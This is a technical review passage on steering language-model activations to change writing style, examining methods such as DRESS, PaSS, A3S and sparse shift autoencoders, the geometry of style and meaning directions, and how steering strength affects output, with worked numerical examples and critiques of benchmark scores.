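The basic strength of the edit along each direction is the average difference's component along it, $\bar\delta \cdot v_j$. DRESS then adjusts this for every token, but Ma and colleagues also tested a version with fixed strength, called DRESS\*. Its edit to a head is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{16} \lambda\,(\bar\delta \cdot v_j)\,v_j = \lambda\,P\,\bar\delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the overall strength and $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and deletes the rest. So the edit is the old mean-difference vector after a filter. If DRESS\* kept all 128 directions, $P$ would change nothing and the edit would be the mean difference itself.

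In the example, the filter turns the average difference (3, 0, 0.5) into (3, 0, 0). The war direction takes up one of the subspace's dimensions but does no harm, because the average difference along it is 0. The result is still a single vector per head, so having 16 directions makes the edit more flexible only once their strengths can vary separately.

The filter can't remove much, however. The part of the average difference that it deletes lies outside the subspace, and no direction there has a singular value above $\sigma_{17}$. Since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, the deleted part can't be longer than

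$$\|\bar\delta - P\bar\delta\| \le \frac{\sigma_{17}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This is the typical size of the differences along the largest direction that DRESS discards. A large content difference shared by most of the pairs will therefore mostly survive. Suppose the rewriter in the example had made every styled answer more polite by 2, so the last column was 2, 2, 2, 2. The average difference would be (3, 0, 2), and the first singular direction would become about (0.85, 0, 0.53), a mixture of archaic wording and politeness. The filtered vector would be about (3.07, 0, 1.89), which retains 95% of the unwanted politeness.

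If GPT-4 regularly replaced technology with magic when it wrote the styled answers, as some of the printed pairs suggest, SVD would probably include that change in the style subspace too. SVD is better at filtering out small, inconsistent differences, but averaging over thousands of pairs already reduces those.

### Whether a large space keeps style and meaning apart

DRESS relies on the idea that a very large network represents different functions, such as style and meaning, in nearly perpendicular directions. Ma and colleagues cite two papers for this, but neither is about the activations of language models.

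Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, analyze how well a two-layer network with random first-layer weights can learn when the input examples are nearly perpendicular. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, study models that handle images and text. They find that distinct directions among a model's weights can govern separate tasks, which is why adding or subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning works. This is closer to the idea behind DRESS, although DRESS uses directions among activations rather than weights.

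Two random directions in a head's 128 dimensions are indeed close to perpendicular, but a subspace of $K$ directions catches more of a random vector than a single direction does. In $d$ dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's components add up to 1, and if the vector is random, each square averages $1/d$. The share of its squared length that falls in the subspace therefore averages

$$\frac{K}{d} = \frac{16}{128} = 12.5\%$$

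If stray content in the average difference pointed in a random direction, the filter would shrink it to about 35% of its length (as opposed to its squared length). A larger network doesn't improve this, because the edit takes place inside individual heads, which have 128 dimensions here and in the much smaller LLaMA-7B.

Meaning presumably also takes up more than one direction. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space typically contain a pair of directions, one from each, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. If meaning took up more than 112 of a head's 128 dimensions, it would have to share at least one direction with the style subspace.

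And even if style and meaning were perpendicular within a head, they need not stay so. The head's output matrix $Q$ turns two activation vectors $a$ and $b$ into $Qa$ and $Qb$, and these can point in similar directions even if $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. For example, the matrix

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

leaves (1, 0) as it is but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), so the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71. The layer then adds up the results from all its heads, and one head's style may overlap with another head's meaning.

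Later layers also rescale the vectors they receive to a standard size. For example, if the first number in a vector represents meaning and the second represents style, an edit that adds 4 to the style component changes (3, 0) to (3, 4). The meaning component is 1 when the original vector is rescaled to length 1, but 0.6 when the edited vector is. A strong enough edit can therefore weaken the meaning even when the style and meaning directions are perpendicular.

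### The best theoretical case for perpendicular concepts

A more careful argument comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They look at the last step of a language model, where it compares its final vector $h$ with a vector $g_y$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(y) = \frac{e^{h \cdot g_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{h \cdot g_{y'}}}$$

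The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then $h \cdot (g_{\text{queen}} - g_{\text{king}})$, and adding a steering vector $a$ to $h$ changes them by $a \cdot (g_{\text{queen}} - g_{\text{king}})$. To change "king" to "queen" without switching to French, $a$ should have a positive dot product with $g_{\text{queen}} - g_{\text{king}}$ and a dot product of 0 with $g_{\text{roi}} - g_{\text{king}}$, since "roi" is French for "king". The steering vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the word differences that express the concept that should stay unchanged.

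Park and colleagues point out that training doesn't fix the angles between the word differences. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and change $h$ to cancel the effect, every product $h \cdot g_y$ stays the same. The model makes the same predictions, but two concepts that were perpendicular may no longer be. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that "models represent concepts as directions" is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

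Attention heads can be transformed in the same way, which affects DRESS directly. Multiplying a head's activation by $A$ and its output matrix by the inverse of $A$ leaves the result the head passes on unchanged, but SVD could then pick different directions. In the example with four pairs, suppose the head stored politeness on a scale three times as large and the output matrix divided it by 3. The sum of squares for politeness would rise from 10 to 90, and the two-direction subspace would consist of politeness and archaic wording, although the model behaved as before.

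Ordinary angles may still be meaningful. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simplified model of language to show that the training method can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular. In real text, though, style and topic are often not independent.

Park and colleagues instead define a new measure of angle, the causal inner product, under which "causally separable" concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them freely and in isolation, as language and sex vary in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". For two concept directions $g_W$ and $g_Z$, which are average differences between word vectors, the measure is

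$$\langle g_W, g_Z \rangle_C = g_W^\top\, C^{-1} g_Z$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the directions along which word vectors vary a lot and stretches those along which they vary little. It also gives the steering vector for concept $W$, which is $C^{-1} g_W$. The researchers prove that a vector with the right products changes the target concept and leaves every separable concept's probabilities alone.

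The formula for the measure requires as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions (4,096 in the model the researchers tested), with directions that span the space. It also requires that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept doesn't help predict its value on a separable one. Even under these conditions, one scaling choice per dimension remains free, and the researchers take the simplest option because they have no principle for choosing.

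Common and rare synonyms may come close to meeting these conditions, but Shakespearean English doesn't. It has no word for a microchip, so archaism and topic can't be combined freely. Archaic words are also more common in some subjects than in others.

In experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, word pairs gave a consistent direction for nearly all of 27 concepts, such as singular and plural. Most pairs of unrelated concepts were close to perpendicular under both the new measure and ordinary angles. In Gemma-2B, ordinary angles did not track meaning at all. One exception in LLaMA-2 was the direction from common to uncommon words, such as from "bad" to "terrible", which overlapped with many concepts that should have been separable. This is probably the closest of the 27 concepts to a style, although "terrible" also means something worse than "bad".

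The researchers also tested steering on sentence openings such as "Long live the". Adding the male-to-female vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but left the odds of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these results are less informative about the model than they seem. It mainly tests the follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. After the same kind of rescaling, categories of randomly chosen objects also looked perpendicular, as did concepts built from random, untrained word vectors. Joy and sadness looked perpendicular too, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The critique explains that word vectors with thousands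 of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and that the rescaling pushes them all further that way.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the last step, because a product near 0 means that steering leaves the other word choice unchanged, whatever the reason for it. But it makes perpendicular directions under this measure weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. Park and colleagues also say that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers, which DRESS edits. Their theory covers the choice of the next word, while the error in the tourist example was about whether to ask a question or answer one.

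### Removing one classifier direction at a time

SVD ranks directions by how far the activations differ. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) instead look for directions that best reveal the property. Their method, PaSS, covers six "personas", including the simple styles of using emoji and writing in capitals. They give a model 350 maths problems, each with the instruction "You are an assistant" and again with a persona instruction such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji". They then average one layer's activations over all the tokens of each prompt.

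To find the subspace, they use iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove a protected attribute from a model's representations:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights $w$ form a direction.
2. Remove that direction from every activation $x$, which leaves $x - \frac{x \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$.
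3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is close to chance.

The removed directions form the persona subspace, and Malik and ElSherief treat everything else as content. At the layer they examined most closely, they found 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama-3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B. By the earlier calculation, a random vector would have about 0.5% of its squared length in 22 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, compared with 12.5% in a head's subspace in DRESS.

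Removing one direction usually isn't enough because the classifier's direction can differ from the average difference between the sets. Suppose the average difference is (2, 0), but the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to style. A good classifier will subtract some of the second coordinate to cancel this noise, so its direction might be (2, −1). Removing that direction leaves an average difference of (0.4, 0.8), which the next classifier can detect.

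Removing (2, 0) itself would have made the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this idea on gender in word vectors. Removing the average difference once made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of the iterative method did, and it changed other relations between words less. So the 18 to 36 directions in PaSS don't show that a persona has that many parts. Some may have been found only because the classifiers repeatedly failed to find the average difference.

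The emoji results fit this explanation fairly well. The model's answers averaged 9.5 emoji with only the first direction and 13.5 with all 22. Malik and ElSherief also report that the later directions increasingly erased content.

Ranking directions by how well they reveal a style can pick up a small but consistent cue that SVD might miss, and it doesn't select a direction just because pairs vary a lot along it. But a classifier will use any consistent difference, intended or not. In PaSS, both prompts contain the same maths problem, which rules out differences in topic, but one always has extra words, and the classifier could learn to detect those. At best, it finds the model's response to an instruction to use emoji, which may differ from how the model represents text that contains them. This matters less for PaSS than it would for DRESS, because PaSS only strengthens or weakens a persona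 that the prompt already requests.

Malik and ElSherief tested whether classifiers could still detect the persona in the content part of Llama's activations. Linear classifiers scored between 49% and 55%, close to chance, but non-linear ones scored between 63% and 79%, so the content part still contains information about the persona. Content leaking into the persona subspace is a bigger problem for editing style, because changing the persona then changes that content too. Reducing a classifier's accuracy to chance doesn't rule out this leak, and neither does choosing heads by their probe accuracy, as DRESS does.

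## Styles made of several components

DRESS edits each attention head within 16 directions, while ITI and StyleVector use a single direction at each place they edit. An individual author's style may need more than one direction, because it seems to have several parts. One person may write short sentences, joke a lot and avoid metaphors, and another may share any one of these habits without the others. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) builds a steering vector out of such parts. Its method, A3S, rewrites a text in another person's style while trying to keep the meaning.

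### One direction per aspect

A3S starts from an exemplar, which is a text by the target author or several of the author's posts joined together. The model rewrites the exemplar so that one aspect takes the opposite value. For tone, a funny text becomes serious. For perspective, "I" becomes "she" or "he". A rambling structure becomes a tight one, and figurative language becomes literal. There are similar prompts for vocabulary, syntax and surface features such as capitals and emoji. The direction for aspect $d$ at one layer is the average difference between the exemplar and four such rewrites:

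$$s_d = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left[h(t) - h(r_{d,k})\right]$$

Here $t$ is the exemplar, $r_{d,k}$ is a rewrite, and $h$ averages the layer's activations over all the tokens of a text. (The paper also says that the model always picks the most probable next token. In that case, four rewrites from the same prompt would be identical, so the averaging may do less than it seems.)

A plain average of the aspect vectors would let opposing parts cancel. Tran and colleagues instead adapt PCB-Merging, a rule for combining the weights of several models:

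$$s = \sum_d (R_d + A_d) \odot s_d$$

For each entry of the vector, $R_d$ is aspect $d$'s share of the total absolute value across aspects. $A_d$ is the cosine similarity between $s_d$ and the other aspects combined, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The rule therefore favours aspects that are large at a given entry and that agree with the rest overall.

Suppose there are only two aspect vectors, (4, 3) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 1), so the second number is 25% of the first. The cosine similarity between them is 0.63. For the second number, the weights are 0.75 + 0.63 for the first vector and 0.25 + 0.63 for the second. The merged vector is about (9.0, 3.3), in which the second number is 36% of the first. The second entries, 3 and −1, cancel less than they do in the average because the larger one gets more weight.

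The result is still one vector per layer for each author. A3S adjusts that vector's strength for each input, so a user can't strengthen the tone without also changing the structure. A3S tests whether combining several contrasts produces a better single direction, which is a narrower question than whether an edit needs several directions.

### Rewrites that change more than one aspect

Tran and colleagues tested whether the rewrites isolate an aspect by having GPT-4.1 score how much each of six aspects had changed in 200 rewrites per aspect. For each aspect, the table shows the share of rewrites in which the intended aspect changed most, and the style similarity achieved by steering Llama-3.2-3B with that aspect's direction alone. Style similarity is the cosine similarity between the style embeddings of the output and the exemplar. The embeddings come from StyleCAV, a model trained to recognize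 authors across different topics.

| Aspect | Intended aspect changed most | Style similarity when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.985 | 0.310 |
| Tone | 0.935 | 0.427 |
| Syntax | 0.870 | 0.333 |
| Perspective | 0.635 | 0.403 |
| Figurative language | 0.505 | 0.463 |
| Structure | 0.255 | 0.399 |

Picking an aspect at random would give about 0.17, so the structure rewrites are only slightly better than chance. This is understandable because reorganizing a text usually changes its sentences and wording too.

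The purest rewrites don't give the best directions. Vocabulary is the purest of the six aspects but has the lowest similarity, while figurative language has the highest similarity and is pure only half the time. The four aspects A3S uses (figurative language, tone, perspective and structure) include the three least pure. A rewrite that changes many things at once may capture more of how the author writes. That is useful for imitation, but it weakens the idea that each direction represents one component of style.

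Merging aspects also improves little on the best single aspect. Figurative language alone scores 0.463, figurative language and tone together score 0.483, and all four chosen aspects score 0.485. Using all seven lowers the score to 0.388. The merging rule does not always beat a plain average. It scores higher with the four chosen aspects (0.485 versus 0.442), about the same with three (0.461 versus 0.462), and slightly lower with seven.

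A vector made with neutral paraphrases scores only 0.055, far below every aspect in the table. So most of the improvement on Llama comes from contrasting the exemplar with its opposite. A neutral paraphrase probably stays closer to the exemplar, which would make the difference vector shorter and the edit weaker. The neutral vector also preserved more meaning, which is consistent with a weaker edit.

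### What the aspects have in common

Every pair of aspect vectors points in a similar direction when averaged over 15 target authors. Tran and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the strongest shared direction and removed it from each vector. After the removal, 60% of the pairs had a negative cosine similarity. The vectors for perspective and structure, which concern the text as a whole, had negative similarity to those for syntax and vocabulary.

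On average, the remainders had 63% of the length of the original vectors. The remainder and the shared part are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem rather than adding up to 100%. A vector with a 63% remainder therefore has a larger shared part, at about 78%. The remainder is much smaller for tone (36%) and vocabulary (37%) than for figurative language and structure (about 83%).

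Removing what a few vectors share tends to make the remainders point apart even if the aspects don't conflict, which makes the negative similarities less surprising. For example, the aspect vectors (5, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1) share the 5 and are otherwise unrelated. Their strongest shared direction is their average, (5, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Removing it leaves (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its two counterparts, and any two of these have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The grouping of perspective and structure against syntax and vocabulary is therefore more informative than the 60%.

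To find out whether the remainders affect style, the researchers steered Llama with vectors of the form

$$v(\lambda) = u + \lambda r$$

where $u$ is the shared direction, $r$ is the merged remainders, and $\lambda$ sets how much of them to add. At a fixed steering strength of 0.5, they measured these style similarities:

| Vector | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| Shared direction, remainder reversed ($\lambda = -1$) | 0.153 |
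| Shared direction only ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.267 |
| Shared direction plus remainder ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.339 |
| Shared direction plus amplified remainder ($\lambda = 1.5$) | 0.359 |
| Remainder only | −0.166 |

The gap between 0.153 and 0.339 is good evidence that the remainder carries style, because reversing the remainder changes the vector's length about as much as adding it does. Without that comparison, the higher score could come from the added length alone, whatever the remainder contains. Strength affects the score a good deal, and the shared direction alone scores only 0.088 at a strength of 0.4.

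The remainder alone does almost nothing. At a strength of 0.4, it scored −0.218 on the development set, compared with −0.196 without steering. It helps only in combination with the shared direction.

### Whether the shared part is the author's style

Tran and colleagues call the shared part an "authorship backbone", but they acknowledge that it may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. This is likely, because the way the aspect vectors are constructed means that each one includes the difference between human and model writing, which was already a problem for StyleVector.

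In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) found a direction in each layer of a language model that separates human-written from AI-written texts. A simple classifier that used only a text's alignment with these directions was almost perfect on texts like its training data. On texts from AI models it hadn't been trained on, its F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) were still above 92 out of 100.

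An exemplar made of Reddit posts, with missing capitals and sudden changes of subject, would differ from almost any tidy rewrite in the same ways. The author shares those habits with many other people on Reddit. One could compare the shared directions of different authors. If they were nearly the same, much of the effect of A3S would be a general move towards casual human writing.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific abstracts, has the same problem. It steered Qwen3-4B with two kinds of vector. The first was the activations for three of an author's abstracts minus those for the model's own abstracts of the same papers. The second was a trained network's prediction from the author's three abstracts. A classifier choosing among 203 authors attributed 34.5% of the abstracts generated with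 the calculated vectors to the right author, and 35.0% of those generated with the predicted ones. Yet the two kinds of vector were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.04.

Popp and colleagues conclude that an author's style doesn't require one particular direction. This is a stronger claim than that a style has several components, since two unrelated vectors seem to have the same effect. But the classifier already attributed 31.0% of the unsteered abstracts correctly, because authors tend to write about their own topics, and steering with the two vectors raised the number of correct attributions by only seven and eight. The gains were 3.3 and 5.5 percentage points for 328 new authors, so the effect is probably real but small. Popp and colleagues point out that it could also be a general shift towards human-written abstracts.

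### Copying and length in the benchmark scores

Tran and colleagues compared A3S with prompting, with two single-direction steering methods, and with TinyStyler, a small model that other researchers trained to rewrite text from an embedding of an author's style. These are the results for Reddit comments, where every method except TinyStyler used Qwen3-4B:

| Method | StyleCAV | LUAR | Meaning | Overlap with exemplar | Length relative to source |
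|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.737 | 0.770 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with style analysis | 0.533 | 0.653 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Konen and colleagues' vector | 0.512 | 0.651 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| StyleVector | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| TinyStyler | 0.788 | 0.648 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.678 | 0.665 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

StyleCAV and LUAR are style embeddings, and their cosine similarity scores are rescaled so that 0 becomes 0.5. Meaning is the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the output and the source. Overlap measures how many words the output shares with the exemplar in the same order.

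Copying the exemplar distorts the style scores. When given the simple prompt, an instruction to imitate the exemplar, the model largely repeats it. With Llama, overlap with the exemplar rises to 0.591 and the StyleCAV score to 0.833, while the meaning score falls to 0.293. A system that ignored the source and returned the exemplar would get a perfect style score, so Tran and colleagues exclude the simple prompt when they rank the methods.

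Style embeddings also differ in how much they respond to content. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on 96 datasets and found that no style embedding was best throughout. LUAR was excellent at finding other texts by the same author, but much worse at ordering texts by style than StyleDistance, which depends less on content. Some versions of the ordering task include a misleading text on the same topic. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that LUAR may benefit from clues in the content. If so, copied phrases could raise its score for reasons unrelated to style. A3S's lead on LUAR is also tiny.

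Length is harder to correct for. A longer output gives an embedding more evidence of style, and TinyStyler's outputs were 4.4 times as long as the source for Reddit comments and 2.3 times as long for tweets. The prompt with style analysis produced the longest outputs but scored poorly on StyleCAV, so length doesn't guarantee a high score. TinyStyler has another advantage on StyleCAV because it takes the same kind of embedding as input. Its lead over A3S, 0.788 to 0.678, is therefore hard to interpret.

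The comparison with StyleVector is cleaner because both methods used the same model and the same search for steering strength. On development texts, A3S scored 0.756 for style and 0.848 for meaning, compared with 0.712 and 0.801 for StyleVector. With a fixed strength, the style gap shrank to 0.012. Using several contrasts therefore seems to produce a better direction, though only slightly better on Qwen. On Llama, style improved more, but meaning got worse. For tweets, StyleCAV rose from 0.567 to 0.763 while meaning fell from 0.704 to 0.551.

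Tran and colleagues expected A3S to have a smaller advantage when the target was only formal or informal writing, because that style should have fewer components. GPT-4.1 did judge A3S and TinyStyler about equal on this task. But the StyleCAV gain over StyleVector on Llama was 0.315 for making formal text informal and 0.005 for the reverse. The gain on Reddit comments was 0.124, between the two. These gains don't fit a simple rule that A3S helps more when a style has more components.

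People preferred A3S to TinyStyler on Reddit comments. Three annotators judged each of 70 pairs and chose A3S in 114 of the 185 judgments that weren't ties, or 61.6% (95% confidence interval 53.3% to 69.7%). The comparison should have favoured TinyStyler, which was trained on data of this kind. The researchers picked the shortest items to save reading time, so the result may not hold for longer texts. GPT-4.1 chose A3S more often, in 71.2% of its untied judgments on Reddit comments and 80.8% on tweets.

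Some of the printed A3S outputs are hard to read. Given an exemplar with a few words in capitals, a comment that the footballer Marco Verratti is "practically untouchable" became "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!". A style embedding may score such exaggerated misspellings higher than a reader would. In another source text, a player isn't for sale because of a manager's plans, but the output drops that reason and adds "lol" twice.

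### Splitting difference vectors into concepts

A3S uses aspects chosen in advance from books on rhetoric. The components can also be computed from a large set of difference vectors. DRESS does this with SVD, but SVD always returns perpendicular directions, and the real components may not be perpendicular. Suppose half the difference vectors are (1, 0), for archaic wording, and half are (0.6, 0.8), for politeness. SVD returns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), and neither matches the direction for archaic wording or the one for politeness.

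A sparse autoencoder, which builds each input from a few features, can find slanted directions. In this example, the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would let it describe each difference vector with just one feature. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) prove that an autoencoder trained on difference vectors can recover the separate concepts, though not their order or scale, under certain conditions. One condition is that the model represents the concepts linearly. Another is that each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the others change.

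Ordinary contrast pairs for style fail the second condition because the style changes in every pair, so the autoencoder couldn't separate the style from a content difference that all the pairs share. Adding pairs that differ in content but not in style might help. In tests on pairs of words in which two concepts were correlated, Joshi and colleagues recovered the concepts with a score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for a large autoencoder trained on ordinary activations. On longer texts, the advantage was often small.

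Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, apply the idea to mean-difference vectors. They proceed in four steps:

1. Record the activation for every token in a positive and a negative set of texts. Subtract from each positive activation the most similar negative one in its batch.
2. Train an autoencoder with 16 features on the differences. It approximates each difference $x$ as $\hat{x} = W f(x)$, where $f(x)$ has on average four non-zero numbers, none of them negative. The columns of $W$ are the candidate steering vectors.
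3. Steer the model with each candidate and have a language model describe how the answers change.
4. Have language models discard candidates that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described.

The texts were about medicine and safety, not style. For medicine, the positive set came from biomedical questions and the negative set from general instructions. The plain mean-difference vector added a mix of topics to Qwen's answers, including mouse models, disease and, in one case, fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The four vectors left after filtering each added a more specific topic: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings or disease.

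To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept added to each, and measured how similar the names' embeddings were. For the medical texts, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 with the mean-difference vector and 0.33 to 0.46 with the separated ones. The separated vectors were more consistent in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Removing one component from a mean-difference vector changed the model's behaviour in the earlier layers but had little effect in the later ones.

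Filtering explains part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's features with randomly chosen difference vectors and filtered them in the same way, the vectors that passed beat the mean-difference vector in five of seven settings. However, only 13 random vectors passed in total, compared with 36 autoencoder features.

With 16 directions, SVD did about as well as the autoencoder, and its average consistency was higher in five of eight settings. Their results differed more with more directions. In one setting, going from 16 to 128 directions raised the number of usable vectors from 7 to 33 for the autoencoder, but only from 7 to 11 for SVD. So there is little reason to expect an autoencoder to improve on a small subspace like that of DRESS, though it might split a style into finer components.

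Applying this to style would require a different filter, because Hiramatsu and colleagues discard candidates that don't represent a specific concept, including subtle changes of style and tone. It would also require a lot of text, since they sampled 8,192 answers for each set, whereas A3S works from a single exemplar. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also gives similar but not identical components.

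## Setting the strength of the edit

After choosing directions for a style, an editor still has to decide how far to move the activations along them. Too weak an edit leaves the answer plain, while too strong an edit makes the text incoherent, as when Konen and colleagues' model wrote "sadly sadly sadly". The best strength also varies between inputs, so many recent methods recompute it for each input, token or direction.

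### What happens as the strength grows

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyze steering strength in a simplified language model. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping groups of tokens, each standing for one concept. In their example, the groups are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and tokens from that group are more likely to come next than tokens from other groups.

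The model stores one vector $h$ for each context, and a matrix $W$ turns that vector into a score for every next token. The researchers assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the mean $h$ for contexts of the target concept and the mean $h$ for other contexts.

With perfect training, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. Adding $\alpha v$ to the context's vector therefore changes the probability of token $z$ to

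$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without steering, and $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability in the target contexts minus its average in the others. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises that average by moving probability towards tokens with a high $M$. Once the average exceeds a token's $M$, the token starts to lose probability. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining, while those with a low $M$ lose probability from the start.

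Suppose the next word can be "forsooth", "truly" or "really", with $M$ equal to 2, 1 and 0:

| Strength | "forsooth" | "truly" | "really" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |

"Truly" peaks at a strength of about 0.9. In a context where "forsooth" starts at 2% and "really" at 68%, "truly" peaks at about 1.8. The researchers prove that tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. They take this to suggest a useful middle range, in which the target concept is already prominent but the model still has a choice of words. Because the peaks depend on the context, the researchers suggest choosing the strength separately for each prompt.

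As the edit gets stronger, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, so extra strength has little effect once the concept dominates. The probabilities of most other concepts eventually drop to zero. The paper's text describes some of them as returning to their unsteered values, but its formula gives zero. Park and colleagues' theory instead predicts that the probabilities of unrelated concepts stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the two results disagree because they use different assumptions and measure a concept's presence differently.

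They also calculate the effect on cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For small strengths, the increase is approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \times \text{the average variance of } M$$

where the variance is taken over the likely next tokens in each context, and the average over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The damage is greatest in contexts where the likely next words differ a lot in $M$, which is another reason to vary the strength. The researchers conclude that steering always degrades the model's overall performance. For a style edit, that is partly a matter of definition, since a model that writes like Shakespeare should be worse at predicting ordinary text.

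Unlike the simplified model, real models rescale their vectors to a standard size. At a very high strength, the steering vector far outweighs everything else before the rescaling. The researchers prove that the next-token probabilities then approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. This may explain "sadly sadly sadly".

They checked these predictions on eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters, and on 12 concepts such as joy, impoliteness and mathematics. The probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, as predicted. At extreme strength, the most likely next words for the "humorous" vector included "hilarious" and "silly". To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were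 mostly S-shaped, although at some strengths a dash or full stop became the most likely token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest without steering, rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, and then levelled off.

According to the theory, the tokens with the highest $M$ should dominate at high strength, but this was generally true only at the final layer. The theory also treats a concept as a set of words, which suits archaic vocabulary such as "thou" better than it suits long sentences or a digressive structure.

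### How DRESS adapts the strength

DRESS starts from the basic strength along each direction, $\beta_i = \bar\delta \cdot v_i$ (the average difference's component along it), and adjusts it for every token. Ma and colleagues base the adjustment on the gap between the current activation $u$ and the average styled activation $\bar u^{+}$:

$$g = \bar u^{+} - u, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{g \cdot v_i}{\|g\|}, \qquad \alpha_i = \lambda\,(1 + \gamma_i)\,\beta_i$$

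The edit adds $\alpha_i v_i$ for each of the 16 directions. Since $\gamma_i$ is the cosine similarity between the gap and the direction, it lies between −1 and 1, so the strength $\alpha_i$ lies between zero and twice the fixed value $\lambda\beta_i$. The edit is meant to be stronger where the activation still falls short of the target style.

A small example shows a flaw in the formula. Suppose a head has three numbers and its style subspace is spanned by $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The basic strengths are 2 and 0.5, the gap is $(1, -1, \sqrt{2})$ and $\lambda$ is 1. The gap has length 2, so $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ and $\gamma_2 = -0.5$. The strengths are then $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the edit is (3, 0.25, 0).

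However, SVD doesn't determine the sign of its directions, so it could also return $(0, -1, 0)$ as the second direction. Then $\beta_2$ becomes −0.5 and $\gamma_2$ becomes 0.5. The strength is $1.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.75$, and multiplying it by the flipped direction gives an edit of (3, 0.75, 0). The edit along the second axis has tripled, although the model, the data and the current token are the same.

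The fixed part of the edit, $\beta_i v_i$, contains $v_i$ twice, so flipping the sign of $v_i$ leaves it unchanged. The adaptive part, $\gamma_i \beta_i v_i$, contains $v_i$ three times, so flipping the sign reverses it. Flipping every $v_i$ whose $\beta_i$ is negative ensures that a positive $\gamma_i$ always means the activation has further to go towards the style. Without this step, the adjustment along those directions works backwards, weakening the edit where it should strengthen it.

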